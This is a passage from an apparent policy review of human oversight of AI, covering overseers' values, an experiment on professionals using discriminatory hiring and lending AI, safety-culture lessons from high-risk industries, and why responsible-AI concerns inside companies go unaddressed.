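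Requiring a mixed team is sensible, because a biologist and a machine-learning engineer will notice different problems. But the listed qualifications describe what a person has done before, and the appendix does not require a team to show that it can find a dangerous capability that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. A developer could test this itself before relying on the team's verdict. Appendix 3.5 also normally requires developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators. If they search early and find nobody suitable, they may go ahead without them but must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

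## Whether overseers' own values improve their decisions

An overseer can understand exactly what an AI system has done and still let it through because they don't consider the outcome a failure. This judgement is easy to overlook with medical scans, because everyone agrees that a missed tumour is an error. But people can disagree about a hiring score that favours one nationality. A recruiter who considers nationality a fair predictor of performance may think the score is accurate, while a colleague who considers its use discriminatory thinks it is faulty, even if both have the same training and have noticed the same pattern.

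In signal detection terms, overseers' values determine which outputs they count as faulty and affect their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before raising a flag. Someone who thinks wrongly rejecting an applicant does serious harm will probably raise a flag on weaker evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that the overseer's role under Article 14 includes protecting fundamental rights as well as checking accuracy, and asks whether an employer's overseer must then follow the AI supplier's interpretation of fairness. Without clear instructions, overseers have to rely on their own view or on what their employer seems to want.

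Sterz and colleagues expect motivated and conscientious people to be more likely to have fitting intentions, but they also describe how the demands of a job can conflict with good intentions. In their example, a human resources manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair scores. If the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper, the manager cannot fully do both.

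### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants.

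The applicants were 528 members of the public in the two countries, who had done two tasks a few months earlier. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to repay. The hiring professionals earned money for each correct sum by one of the people they had chosen, and the bankers earned what one of their chosen applicants had repaid. Neither group earned anything extra for choosing fairly.

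The researchers trained the AI on data from these 528 people. A "fair" version predicted performance from age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic the AI used. The researchers also told them which version they had, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

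Before choosing, all participants stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. Gender mattered least on average, but 51 per cent preferred men. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same small extent, although the researchers had predicted that participants would follow the fair AI more often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, also gives the results that the professionals would have achieved by always following the AI.

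| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in choices | Towards women | None apparent | Towards men |
| Nationality bias in choices | Towards Germans | Towards Germans | More strongly towards Germans |
| Average repayment from bankers' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Average repayment from the AI's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Average sums by people whom hiring professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
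| Average sums by people whom the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Although the professionals made little use of the AI's advice, it changed whom they were likely to choose. Without AI, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. The fair AI removed this bias, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a bias against women. The fair AI did not remove their bias in favour of Germans, and the discriminatory AI increased it. The overseers therefore failed to cancel out the AI's discrimination, even though they knew about it.

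The professionals' own preferences also shaped their choices. The more strongly someone had said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this relationship was about equally strong without AI, with the fair AI and with the discriminatory AI. Some researchers had feared that a fair AI would give prejudiced users a more accurate starting point from which to discriminate. This result partly eases that fear, but it also means that an employer who installs a fair AI still has to deal with the biases of the people using it.

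The full report found no significant link between how much participants said they valued fairness relative to efficiency and how closely they followed the AI. Their average answer was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers meant more weight on fairness. Even people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The analysis did not directly test whether people who valued fairness discriminated less, so it cannot rule that out. But it gives employers a reason to doubt that asking job candidates about their values will identify good overseers.

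The experiment measured real choices with money at stake, which makes it better evidence than a survey. It did not measure a hit rate, because the researchers looked for bias across many choices rather than labelling individual recommendations as faulty. The setting was also artificial, since recruiters normally know much more about applicants than six characteristics, and few jobs consist of adding up numbers. The earnings that participants missed by ignoring the AI may be overstated, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of people. Finally, defining fairness as removing gender and nationality from the data is narrow. An AI that uses income, for example, can still put women at a disadvantage, because income can differ between men and women.

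Accounts of the results vary. An early summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". That fits the 55 per cent figure but leaves out the advice's effect on applicants. The full report states at one point that both AIs reduced gender discrimination, whereas the paper reports that the discriminatory AI reversed it. In both versions the discriminatory AI moved choices towards men, but the size of the shift is less certain.

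### Loyalty to the employer

The experiment did not give participants an employer's policy to follow or defy. The often-repeated finding that professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness comes from follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers. In one-hour sessions, the volunteers repeated part of the task while thinking aloud and discussed their work. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. One German banker asked whose perspective to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most of the volunteers did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination.

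The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness" without mentioning that this finding came from only 13 volunteers. A reader could easily attribute it to all 1,411 participants. The finding can show that some professionals reason this way, but not how common this is or whether they would act on it.

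The finding is still plausible, since staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed faulty debt notices under targets that rewarded volume. It also affects which remedy would work. Training or a better warning tool may help overseers who approve an output because they don't see that it is unfair. If they see the unfairness and approve the output for the company's sake, the employer has to change what it asks of them, including what it rewards with pay and promotion.

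The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend such guidance, along with reviews of overrides to detect bias, but they tested neither. Reviews could discourage justified overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they cannot easily explain what is wrong with it. An employer could reduce this risk by also reviewing a sample of the outputs that overseers accepted, so that agreeing with the AI is not always the easier option.

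### Following advice that fits a prior view

Some research suggests that people are more willing to follow an AI when its advice matches what they already believe, a tendency called *selective adherence*. In automation bias, by contrast, people defer to the machine in general. Selective adherence is a particular problem for oversight because an AI trained on past human decisions may have learned the same prejudices as the person checking it, who would then be least likely to object when its advice reflects those prejudices.

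Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought* (2023), tested a version of this with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two locations from which to help close off the area. A mock AI recommended one of them. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location would fit officers' professional judgement. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, officers expect the robbers to escape by motorway in a fast car. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the expected location and whether it gave a reason.

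Officers trusted the AI's recommendation more when it matched their own judgement. When the AI gave no reason, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.26 for matching advice and 4.73 for conflicting advice. When it gave a reason, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Across the 294 completed scenarios, matching advice had a statistically significant effect on trust, but giving a reason did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

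Selten and colleagues argue that officers who compare advice with their own knowledge can catch an AI's mistakes, but will probably miss those that match their own biases. A fair AI may also fail to persuade a biased officer, because its advice will look wrong to them. However, the scenarios had no known correct answer, so the study cannot show whether officers' judgement improved or worsened their decisions. Distrusting advice that conflicts with years of experience is often sensible. The study also concerned professional knowledge about escape routes, which is quite different from prejudice about a group of people.

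Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested prejudice more directly. Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem was not specific to AI. The pattern did not appear when the experiment was repeated with civil servants. The researchers suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. If so, awareness of a harm can change overseers' decisions, but the researchers did not vary awareness and so could not test this explanation.

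The hiring and lending experiment gives only limited support for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But a banker who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men, even without looking at its advice. If people mainly responded to advice they liked, the discriminatory AI should have influenced those who preferred men more than those who preferred women. Using the AI would then have changed the relationship between people's preferences and their choices, but that relationship stayed about the same. A study has to record what each person would have chosen alone to separate agreement from influence, for example by asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice.

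### Whether a code of ethics changes conduct

Employers often try to influence values by writing them down. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision. Only some participants saw the code first, and there was no statistically significant difference between their answers and those of the other participants.

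This is reasonable evidence that showing developers a general code once does little, but weaker evidence against codes as a whole, because the decisions were hypothetical and a study of this size could miss a small effect. A code might also help in a way the scenarios could not measure, by giving an employee who already objects to something a rule to cite when arguing with a manager.

A more specific message at the moment of decision might work better than a general duty to be fair, but the hiring and lending experiment gives little reason to expect this. Participants were warned that their particular AI could lead them to discriminate, and they still followed it as much as others followed the fair AI. However, everyone with the discriminatory AI received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed it even more without one. An employer could test its own code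 by randomly assigning overseers to different instructions and comparing how they handle the same planted faults.

### How the values of AI staff differ from the public's

The people who build AI decide which failures to test for, so their values can matter before anyone reviews an output. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared 175 AI practitioners with a representative sample of 743 people in the United States. On average, the practitioners rated values such as fairness, privacy and safety as less important than the public did, and they prioritised them differently. Women and Black respondents rated these values as more important than other groups did. Politically liberal respondents were especially likely to prioritise fairness, but people who had experienced discrimination were not. An employer therefore cannot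 infer someone's priorities from their past experiences.

A larger survey, the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of U.S. adults. Despite this gap in optimism, more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

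These differences could affect oversight. A team that expects large benefits from a new model may be more reluctant to delay it and require stronger evidence of harm before objecting. A team that gives privacy a low priority may design few tests for leaks of personal data. But experts also know more about the technology than the public does, so knowledge rather than values may explain some of the gap in optimism. Neither survey involved observing anyone oversee a system, so the results are useful for suggesting what an AI company's staff might overlook but much less useful for predicting how many failures the staff will catch.

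### Hiring for a shared mission

Some AI companies look for recruits who believe in the company's mission, such as making advanced AI safe. The argument for this is that oversight is often repetitive and hard for a manager to check, so an overseer who is barely paying attention may look as diligent as one who is concentrating. Sterz and colleagues expect motivation to help people stay attentive and informed, as well as want the right outcome. Someone who cares about preventing harm may recheck a doubtful result even when nobody would notice if they didn't, and may be willing to report it even if they suffer for it.

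Shared values could instead make oversight worse, because people who join for the same reason may share assumptions about which harms matter. A team that worries mainly about catastrophic misuse could pay little attention to unfair treatment of job applicants, and new members with the same outlook would miss the same problems. Belief in the mission can also weaken objections to a release. Employees who think the world will be safer if their company stays ahead of its rivals may see a delay as a danger in itself.

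Selecting staff for "mission fit" may add to the problem, since fit is a matter of judgement and interviewers may prefer people like themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues state in their full report that the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment were significantly less likely to choose an applicant from another country, although differences in gender, age and education had no such effect. Those professionals had only six facts about each applicant, whereas an interviewer assessing whether a candidate shares the company's outlook has far more room for this kind of preference.

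Both arguments can be right, because one is about how hard people look and the other is about what they look for. A shared mission is most likely to help when the work is tedious and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, such as checking whether a model gives instructions for a dangerous weapon, but most likely to hurt when the team first has to decide what a failure is. None of the experiments described here compared overseers hired for their commitment with equally skilled ones hired without regard to it. A company could do so by planting several kinds of fault, including some that have little to do with its mission, and measuring both groups' hit and false-alarm rates for each kind.

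## What hospitals, aviation and other high-risk industries show about safety culture

An overseer who notices a fault and cares about it still has to tell someone who can act. Whether they do depends partly on the organisation's *safety culture*, the shared habits and expectations that determine how its members treat risk. The term in European rules for advanced AI models is "risk culture". Hospitals, airlines, factories and nuclear plants have had to think about safety culture for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have studied their accidents in detail.

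Two narrower ideas are easier to measure, usually by questionnaire. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors or raise concerns without being punished. *Safety climate* is employees' perception of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. A factory can do well on one and badly on the other, for example if it enforces strict rules on protective equipment but its workers are afraid to contradict the foreman.

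### Where warnings get lost

An organisation fixes a problem only if someone notices it, judges that it is safe to report, and reports it, and people with authority then listen and change something. Suppose each of these five steps succeeds for four in five of the problems that reach it. About a third of all problems would then lead to a change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the organisation removed all fear of reporting, the share would rise to 41 per cent, because some problems would still fail at each of the other four steps. Psychological safety can therefore improve a great deal without preventing many accidents.

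Fear stops some staff from reporting errors. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson quotes two nurses from different teams in the same hospital talking about drug errors. One said "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", and the other said "You get put on trial!"

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather on the space shuttle Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy) applies the lessons of such disasters to AI. According to the paper, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching at temperatures below the rockets' design limits, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

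In her 1996 study of the launch, which Kroll and colleagues draw on, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed it partly to what she called the *normalisation of deviance*. People see a departure from their own standards, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to accept it as normal. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights that landed safely, and each safe landing made the damage look more tolerable. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. A team testing an AI system could similarly come to regard a test that keeps failing as a harmless quirk.

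Boeing's 737 MAX shows that pilots who feel free to speak up still can't report a hazard they don't know about. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence of safety. But the MAX had key differences, and Boeing did not tell pilots about them. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

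An organisation may also respond to a warning by changing the test that produced it instead of fixing the problem. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it rewrote a safety test because its model had failed it.

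### Why counts of reported errors mislead

Managers often judge safety by the number of errors staff report. This number depends on how many errors staff make and what share they report, so it can rank teams in the wrong order. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| | Errors made | Share reported | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Team B | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Team B a year later, under a more open manager | 30 | 80% | 24 |

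Team A makes half as many errors as team B but reports twice as many, so it appears twice as bad. When team B gets a better manager, its errors fall by a quarter while its reports triple. An employer that rewarded low report counts would penalise the new manager for an improvement.

Edmondson came across this problem in a study of drug errors, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight hospital units through daily chart reviews, visits and confidential reports, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors, but units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

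Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that chart reviews also found, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. One would expect this difference if leadership affected reporting, but with only eight units it could be chance. Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected, so the data don't show that the open units were safer.

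### What psychological safety has been shown to improve

For her 1999 study, Edmondson moved from hospitals to 51 teams in a manufacturing company. She asked team members about psychological safety and about "learning behaviour", such as seeking feedback and discussing errors. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in learning behaviour when team members rated both, but only 35 per cent when outside observers rated the learning. The gap suggests that people who feel good about their team rate everything about it more generously. Teams that reported more learning behaviour got better performance ratings from the people who received their work. Once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account, psychological safety had no significant separate effect on those ratings, which fits the idea that psychological safety helps by getting people to talk. However, the ratings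 measured satisfaction with the teams' work, not the number of faults they caught.

Frazier and colleagues (2017) pooled many such studies in a meta-analysis. The table shows some of the average correlations they found with psychological safety, adjusted for the imprecision of the questionnaires.

| Outcome | Individual employees | Whole teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
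| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice (speaking up with ideas or concerns) | 0.31 | – |

The performance figures need particular caution. For individuals, the correlation was 0.40 with subjective ratings of performance but 0.07 with objective measures. It was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured striking results. Frazier and colleagues had only 18 results for individual performance, and the objective figure may rest on very few of them. Even so, their review has much stronger evidence that psychological safety helps people talk and learn than that it makes their work more accurate.

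Research on patient safety leaves a similar gap. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, looked for studies with objective outcomes and found nine, eight of them from the United States. Five reported a significant relationship between psychological safety and outcomes, but the outcomes varied and were sometimes hard to interpret. In one study, psychiatric units with lower psychological safety restrained patients more often, while those with higher psychological safety put more patients in seclusion. Another found no significant link with infections from catheters and central lines, an important result because these infections can be detected without a nurse admitting a mistake. In a third, error rates tended to fall after operating-theatre staff had teamwork training, but psychological safety did not change significantly, so if the training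 helped, it probably did so in some other way. Montgomery and colleagues drew no clear conclusion about whether psychological safety protects patients.

A newer Japanese study, *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement* (Hata, Nitta and colleagues, 2026), appears more positive. It analysed questionnaires from 1,500 staff at a university hospital and found that departments with higher psychological safety had fewer reported incidents affecting patients (standardised estimate −0.67). Hata and colleagues conclude that improving psychological safety is an effective way to reduce harm, but their design cannot support this. Staff answered the questionnaire in April 2021, after the incidents, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Having few incidents may give a department's staff less reason to be afraid. The researchers also dropped the question that comes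 closest to measuring fear of reporting, which asked whether a team holds mistakes against its members, because the answers did not fit with those to the other six questions.

Openness was associated with more recorded errors in Edmondson's eight units and with fewer in the Japanese hospital. Both results may reflect differences in how many errors staff made, how many they reported, or both.

### Whether safety climate predicts later accidents

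Studies of industrial injuries have the same reporting problem. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, cite an American audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. But there are enough of these studies to separate those that predict later accidents from those that look back at past ones.

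Researchers can test whether safety climate predicts accidents by surveying workers in January and counting injuries over the following year. If they count the previous year's injuries instead, they may be measuring how accidents affect workers' opinions, since workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably think less of the company's safety practices. Many researchers have nevertheless treated results from both designs as evidence that a good climate prevents injuries.

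Beus and colleagues report that a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found a correlation of −0.33 between safety climate and injuries in studies that measured climate before the injuries, and −0.22 in studies that measured it afterwards. The first figure means that climate accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in injuries. But Clarke had combined individual workers' opinions with the shared perceptions of whole groups. When Beus and colleagues separated them, they found that past injuries predicted a group's climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis had found that injuries were more closely linked to shared climate than to individual opinions, but it had not separated studies of past injuries from studies of later ones.

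Climate may still have an effect. An accident may worsen the climate, which may then contribute to the next accident. But even a study that measures climate first and counts injuries afterwards can mislead, because a dangerous site will tend to have injuries both before and after the survey, and the early ones may have lowered its score. Some questionnaires also ask how hazardous the job is, which inflates the correlation, because a workplace such as an oil rig is dangerous however well its managers behave.

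Later papers sometimes leave out these qualifications. *How is safety climate formed* (He and colleagues, 2019) calls safety climate a "robust predictor of safety outcomes" and cites Beus and colleagues in support. Beus and colleagues also report a narrower finding that may be more useful to employers. Of the parts of safety climate they examined, workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

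### Just culture

Employees who expect punishment for every mistake will hide their mistakes, but if nobody ever faces consequences, a reckless employee can go on endangering people. *Just culture*, an approach common in aviation and healthcare, tries to avoid both problems by separating honest error from recklessness. A nurse who misreads one of two similar labels has made an honest error, and the right response is to support the nurse and change the labels. A nurse who knowingly skips a required check to leave early has taken an unjustified risk and may face discipline. Many cases fall in between, such as a shortcut that the whole ward uses because there are too few staff. A common test is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation.

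After an accident, it is hard to judge how much blame an operator deserves. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that hindsight leads investigators to focus on what the operator did wrong rather than what made sense at the time. Kroll and colleagues describe how a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure of the whole system. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In a just culture, investigators would consider both the driver's conduct and whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to stay alert while the car drove itself.

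Suppose one recruiter overrides an AI hiring score and the new employee performs badly, while another accepts a score that turns out to be wrong. A just culture would treat both as honest errors if the recruiters had checked properly, and would discipline only someone who approved scores without looking. It would also protect employees who report faults they missed, since employers often have no other way to learn of them.

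### The objection that nobody can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues object to treating safety culture as a tool that an organisation can install. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. It affects which actions people regard as legitimate but does not ensure that they take them. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the airline has already chosen to accept a delay or other short-term loss for the sake of safety.

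The objection explains why some popular remedies work less well than hoped. Kroll and colleagues point to experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was not genuine. Someone in this role may also lack information, protection or influence over the decision. Documents about risk can help if people use them to make decisions, but they can become a formality if staff fill them in only for the record.

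However, the paper's evidence comes largely from disasters. It leaves out companies that rushed their work or discouraged bad news but never had an accident, so the cases can show how a poor culture contributes to disaster but not how often it does. Kroll and colleagues also accept that some team training can substantially improve safety by helping people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles. They therefore reject the idea that a practice will work regardless of who holds power, but not the possibility of deliberate change.

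Their best example of such change comes from *site reliability engineering*, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. One of its tools is the "error budget". If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, it allows itself about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that time, the company can delay the launch of new features. Leaders can usually override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to a rule that management has already accepted, which takes less courage than arguing alone against a deadline. The rule still works only if management is willing to keep it.

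### How far the findings carry over to AI

The findings about fear probably carry over best. Edmondson found large differences between teams in both nursing and manufacturing, where the work has little in common, and engineers and recruiters have no obvious reason to worry less about looking incompetent. Interviews with AI practitioners can test this more directly. The differences also appeared within single organisations. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson calls psychological safety "very much a local phenomenon" that depends on particular doctors and nurse managers. An AI company's average score in a staff survey could therefore hide a frightened team, possibly the one that tests its most dangerous model.

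The findings about accidents are harder to apply to AI because the people who oversee a system may never see the harm it causes, whereas a physical injury such as a broken arm is obvious to everyone nearby. An applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects, for example, usually just gets an email. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities using a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that safe control requires a way to observe what a system is doing and an understanding of how its decisions affect people, and that both were deficient in this case. Psychological safety can help a caseworker who learns of the damage to report it, but someone first has to collect that information from the families.

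Slow feedback makes the normalisation of deviance more likely. Shuttle engineers could inspect the O-rings after each flight, and they still came to accept the damage. A lender may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Meanwhile, each month without visible problems can look like evidence that the system is sound. In site reliability engineering, an outage is visible within minutes and costs the company money, so success in handling outages is weak evidence that similar methods would work for harms that fall on outsiders. Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure to address those harms will have to come from outside the company, for instance through regulation that includes whistleblower protections.

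Industrial safety also relies on learning from minor accidents before a major one happens. This works less well when a company releases an AI model to millions of people at once, because the same fault can affect all of them before anyone has investigated the first report.

Unreported faults can be easier to find in an AI system than on a hospital ward. Kroll and colleagues note that software is easier to trace completely than many other engineered products, though developers often don't record why they made their decisions. An insurer that keeps its AI's inputs and outputs can have independent experts recheck a random sample of last year's claims and compare the faults they find with those that staff reported. Besides counting each team's reports, the insurer could then estimate the share of faults the team reported, which Edmondson could not establish for her eight hospital units.

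## Why concerns raised inside AI teams are acted on or ignored

Psychological safety helps people raise concerns about an AI system, but somebody with authority still has to act on them. When researchers asked people who do fairness, ethics and safety work in technology companies what happens to such concerns, a common answer was that colleagues agreed they were reasonable but had no time to deal with them before the launch.

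### From volunteers to specialists

To design a checklist for finding unfairness in AI systems, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) held interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Their paper, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, reports that most fairness work depended on individuals who happened to care about it. A data scientist described how an engineer would occasionally spot a problem, talk to a colleague and find a fix. Another participant said "there's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so anyone who objected had to be an "annoying squeaky wheel".

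A checkpoint helps because it makes raising concerns a routine part of the work. If every team is asked on a form whether its model treats groups differently, an engineer can report that it does without interrupting colleagues who are trying to finish their work and risking a reputation for it.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Oversight that relies on volunteers is fragile, because people under pressure drop unofficial work first, however much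 they care about it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. The earlier studies mostly describe improvised work by individual advocates. Those from 2023 onwards more often describe specialist jobs, established procedures for testing fairness and, in some companies, performance targets that reward staff for documenting how a model behaves. Deng and colleagues consider this change incomplete and found that practitioners still often lack training and support from their organisations. In the few studies that covered finance, recruitment and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

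### Deadlines and performance measures

A specialist who has time to find faults usually still needs other people's time to fix them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for repairs, such as the budget for relabelling a faulty dataset, and senior leaders had already set the launch date. One interviewee said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams felt they had to "get to launch".

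Teams can act on a review more easily when it happens early. They often consulted the ethics staff after training a model, when almost any serious recommendation meant a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, where a suggestion could change the product's direction without wasting finished work. But an early review can't find faults that appear only in the trained model, so a company also needs to leave time for repairs near the end.

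Fast development causes a similar problem for *hazard analysis*, in which engineers try to work out how a system could fail before it does. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) spoke to eight people who worked on or taught about complex systems. One had invented a method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found the method too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as you finish reviewing a system, you have to start again.

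Performance measures make the pressure of deadlines worse. Companies often judge a product team by revenue or monthly users, and a harm that the team prevents doesn't appear in either number. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. This in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted to prevent harm, so the default was to leave the product alone when the evidence was uncertain.

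Some staff try to get ethical concerns acted on by presenting them as product defects. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This can work well, but only for problems the company already has a reason to fix.

How much a concern would require a company to change can affect whether it is raised and acted on. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work and interviewed 21 of them. The survey was not limited to AI, although most interviewees worked on some kind of "smart" system. One had reported a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. Several well-publicised crane accidents had made everyone anxious about the simulations, and the company investigated and found a data entry error. By contrast,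 an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the business itself, because that would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

One remedy is for leaders to judge teams partly on measures of fairness or safety. An employee in Ali and colleagues' study had been advised that getting the chief executive to do this would change everything. But some of Madaio and colleagues' participants worried that teams would meet a numerical target without making their systems any fairer. The measure also has to be clearly defined. When engineers who tried fairness software asked what score they had to reach, often nobody could give them a clear answer.

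### Who can delay a release

Leadership backing can solve several of these problems, since leaders can move a deadline, pay for a repair and make it respectable to raise the subject. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' study said "that was magic" of a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics. But support that depends on one executive can disappear when that person moves. The intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people.

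Most of these staff could recommend changes but not require them. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure doesn't show what share of all recommendations were not implemented, or how many were sound, but it does show that finding a fault doesn't guarantee it will be fixed.

When the person objecting has no formal authority, the outcome can depend on how much the employer needs them. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees had to write software that rounded down the map coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire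 him if he didn't do the work, so he resigned. Another engineer refused to do a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

Few people can safely make that kind of threat. Respondents said that savings or a lack of dependants made it easier to object, while debts and family responsibilities made it harder. An employee on a temporary work visa who loses their job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. Some people also found it harder to confront a friendly boss.

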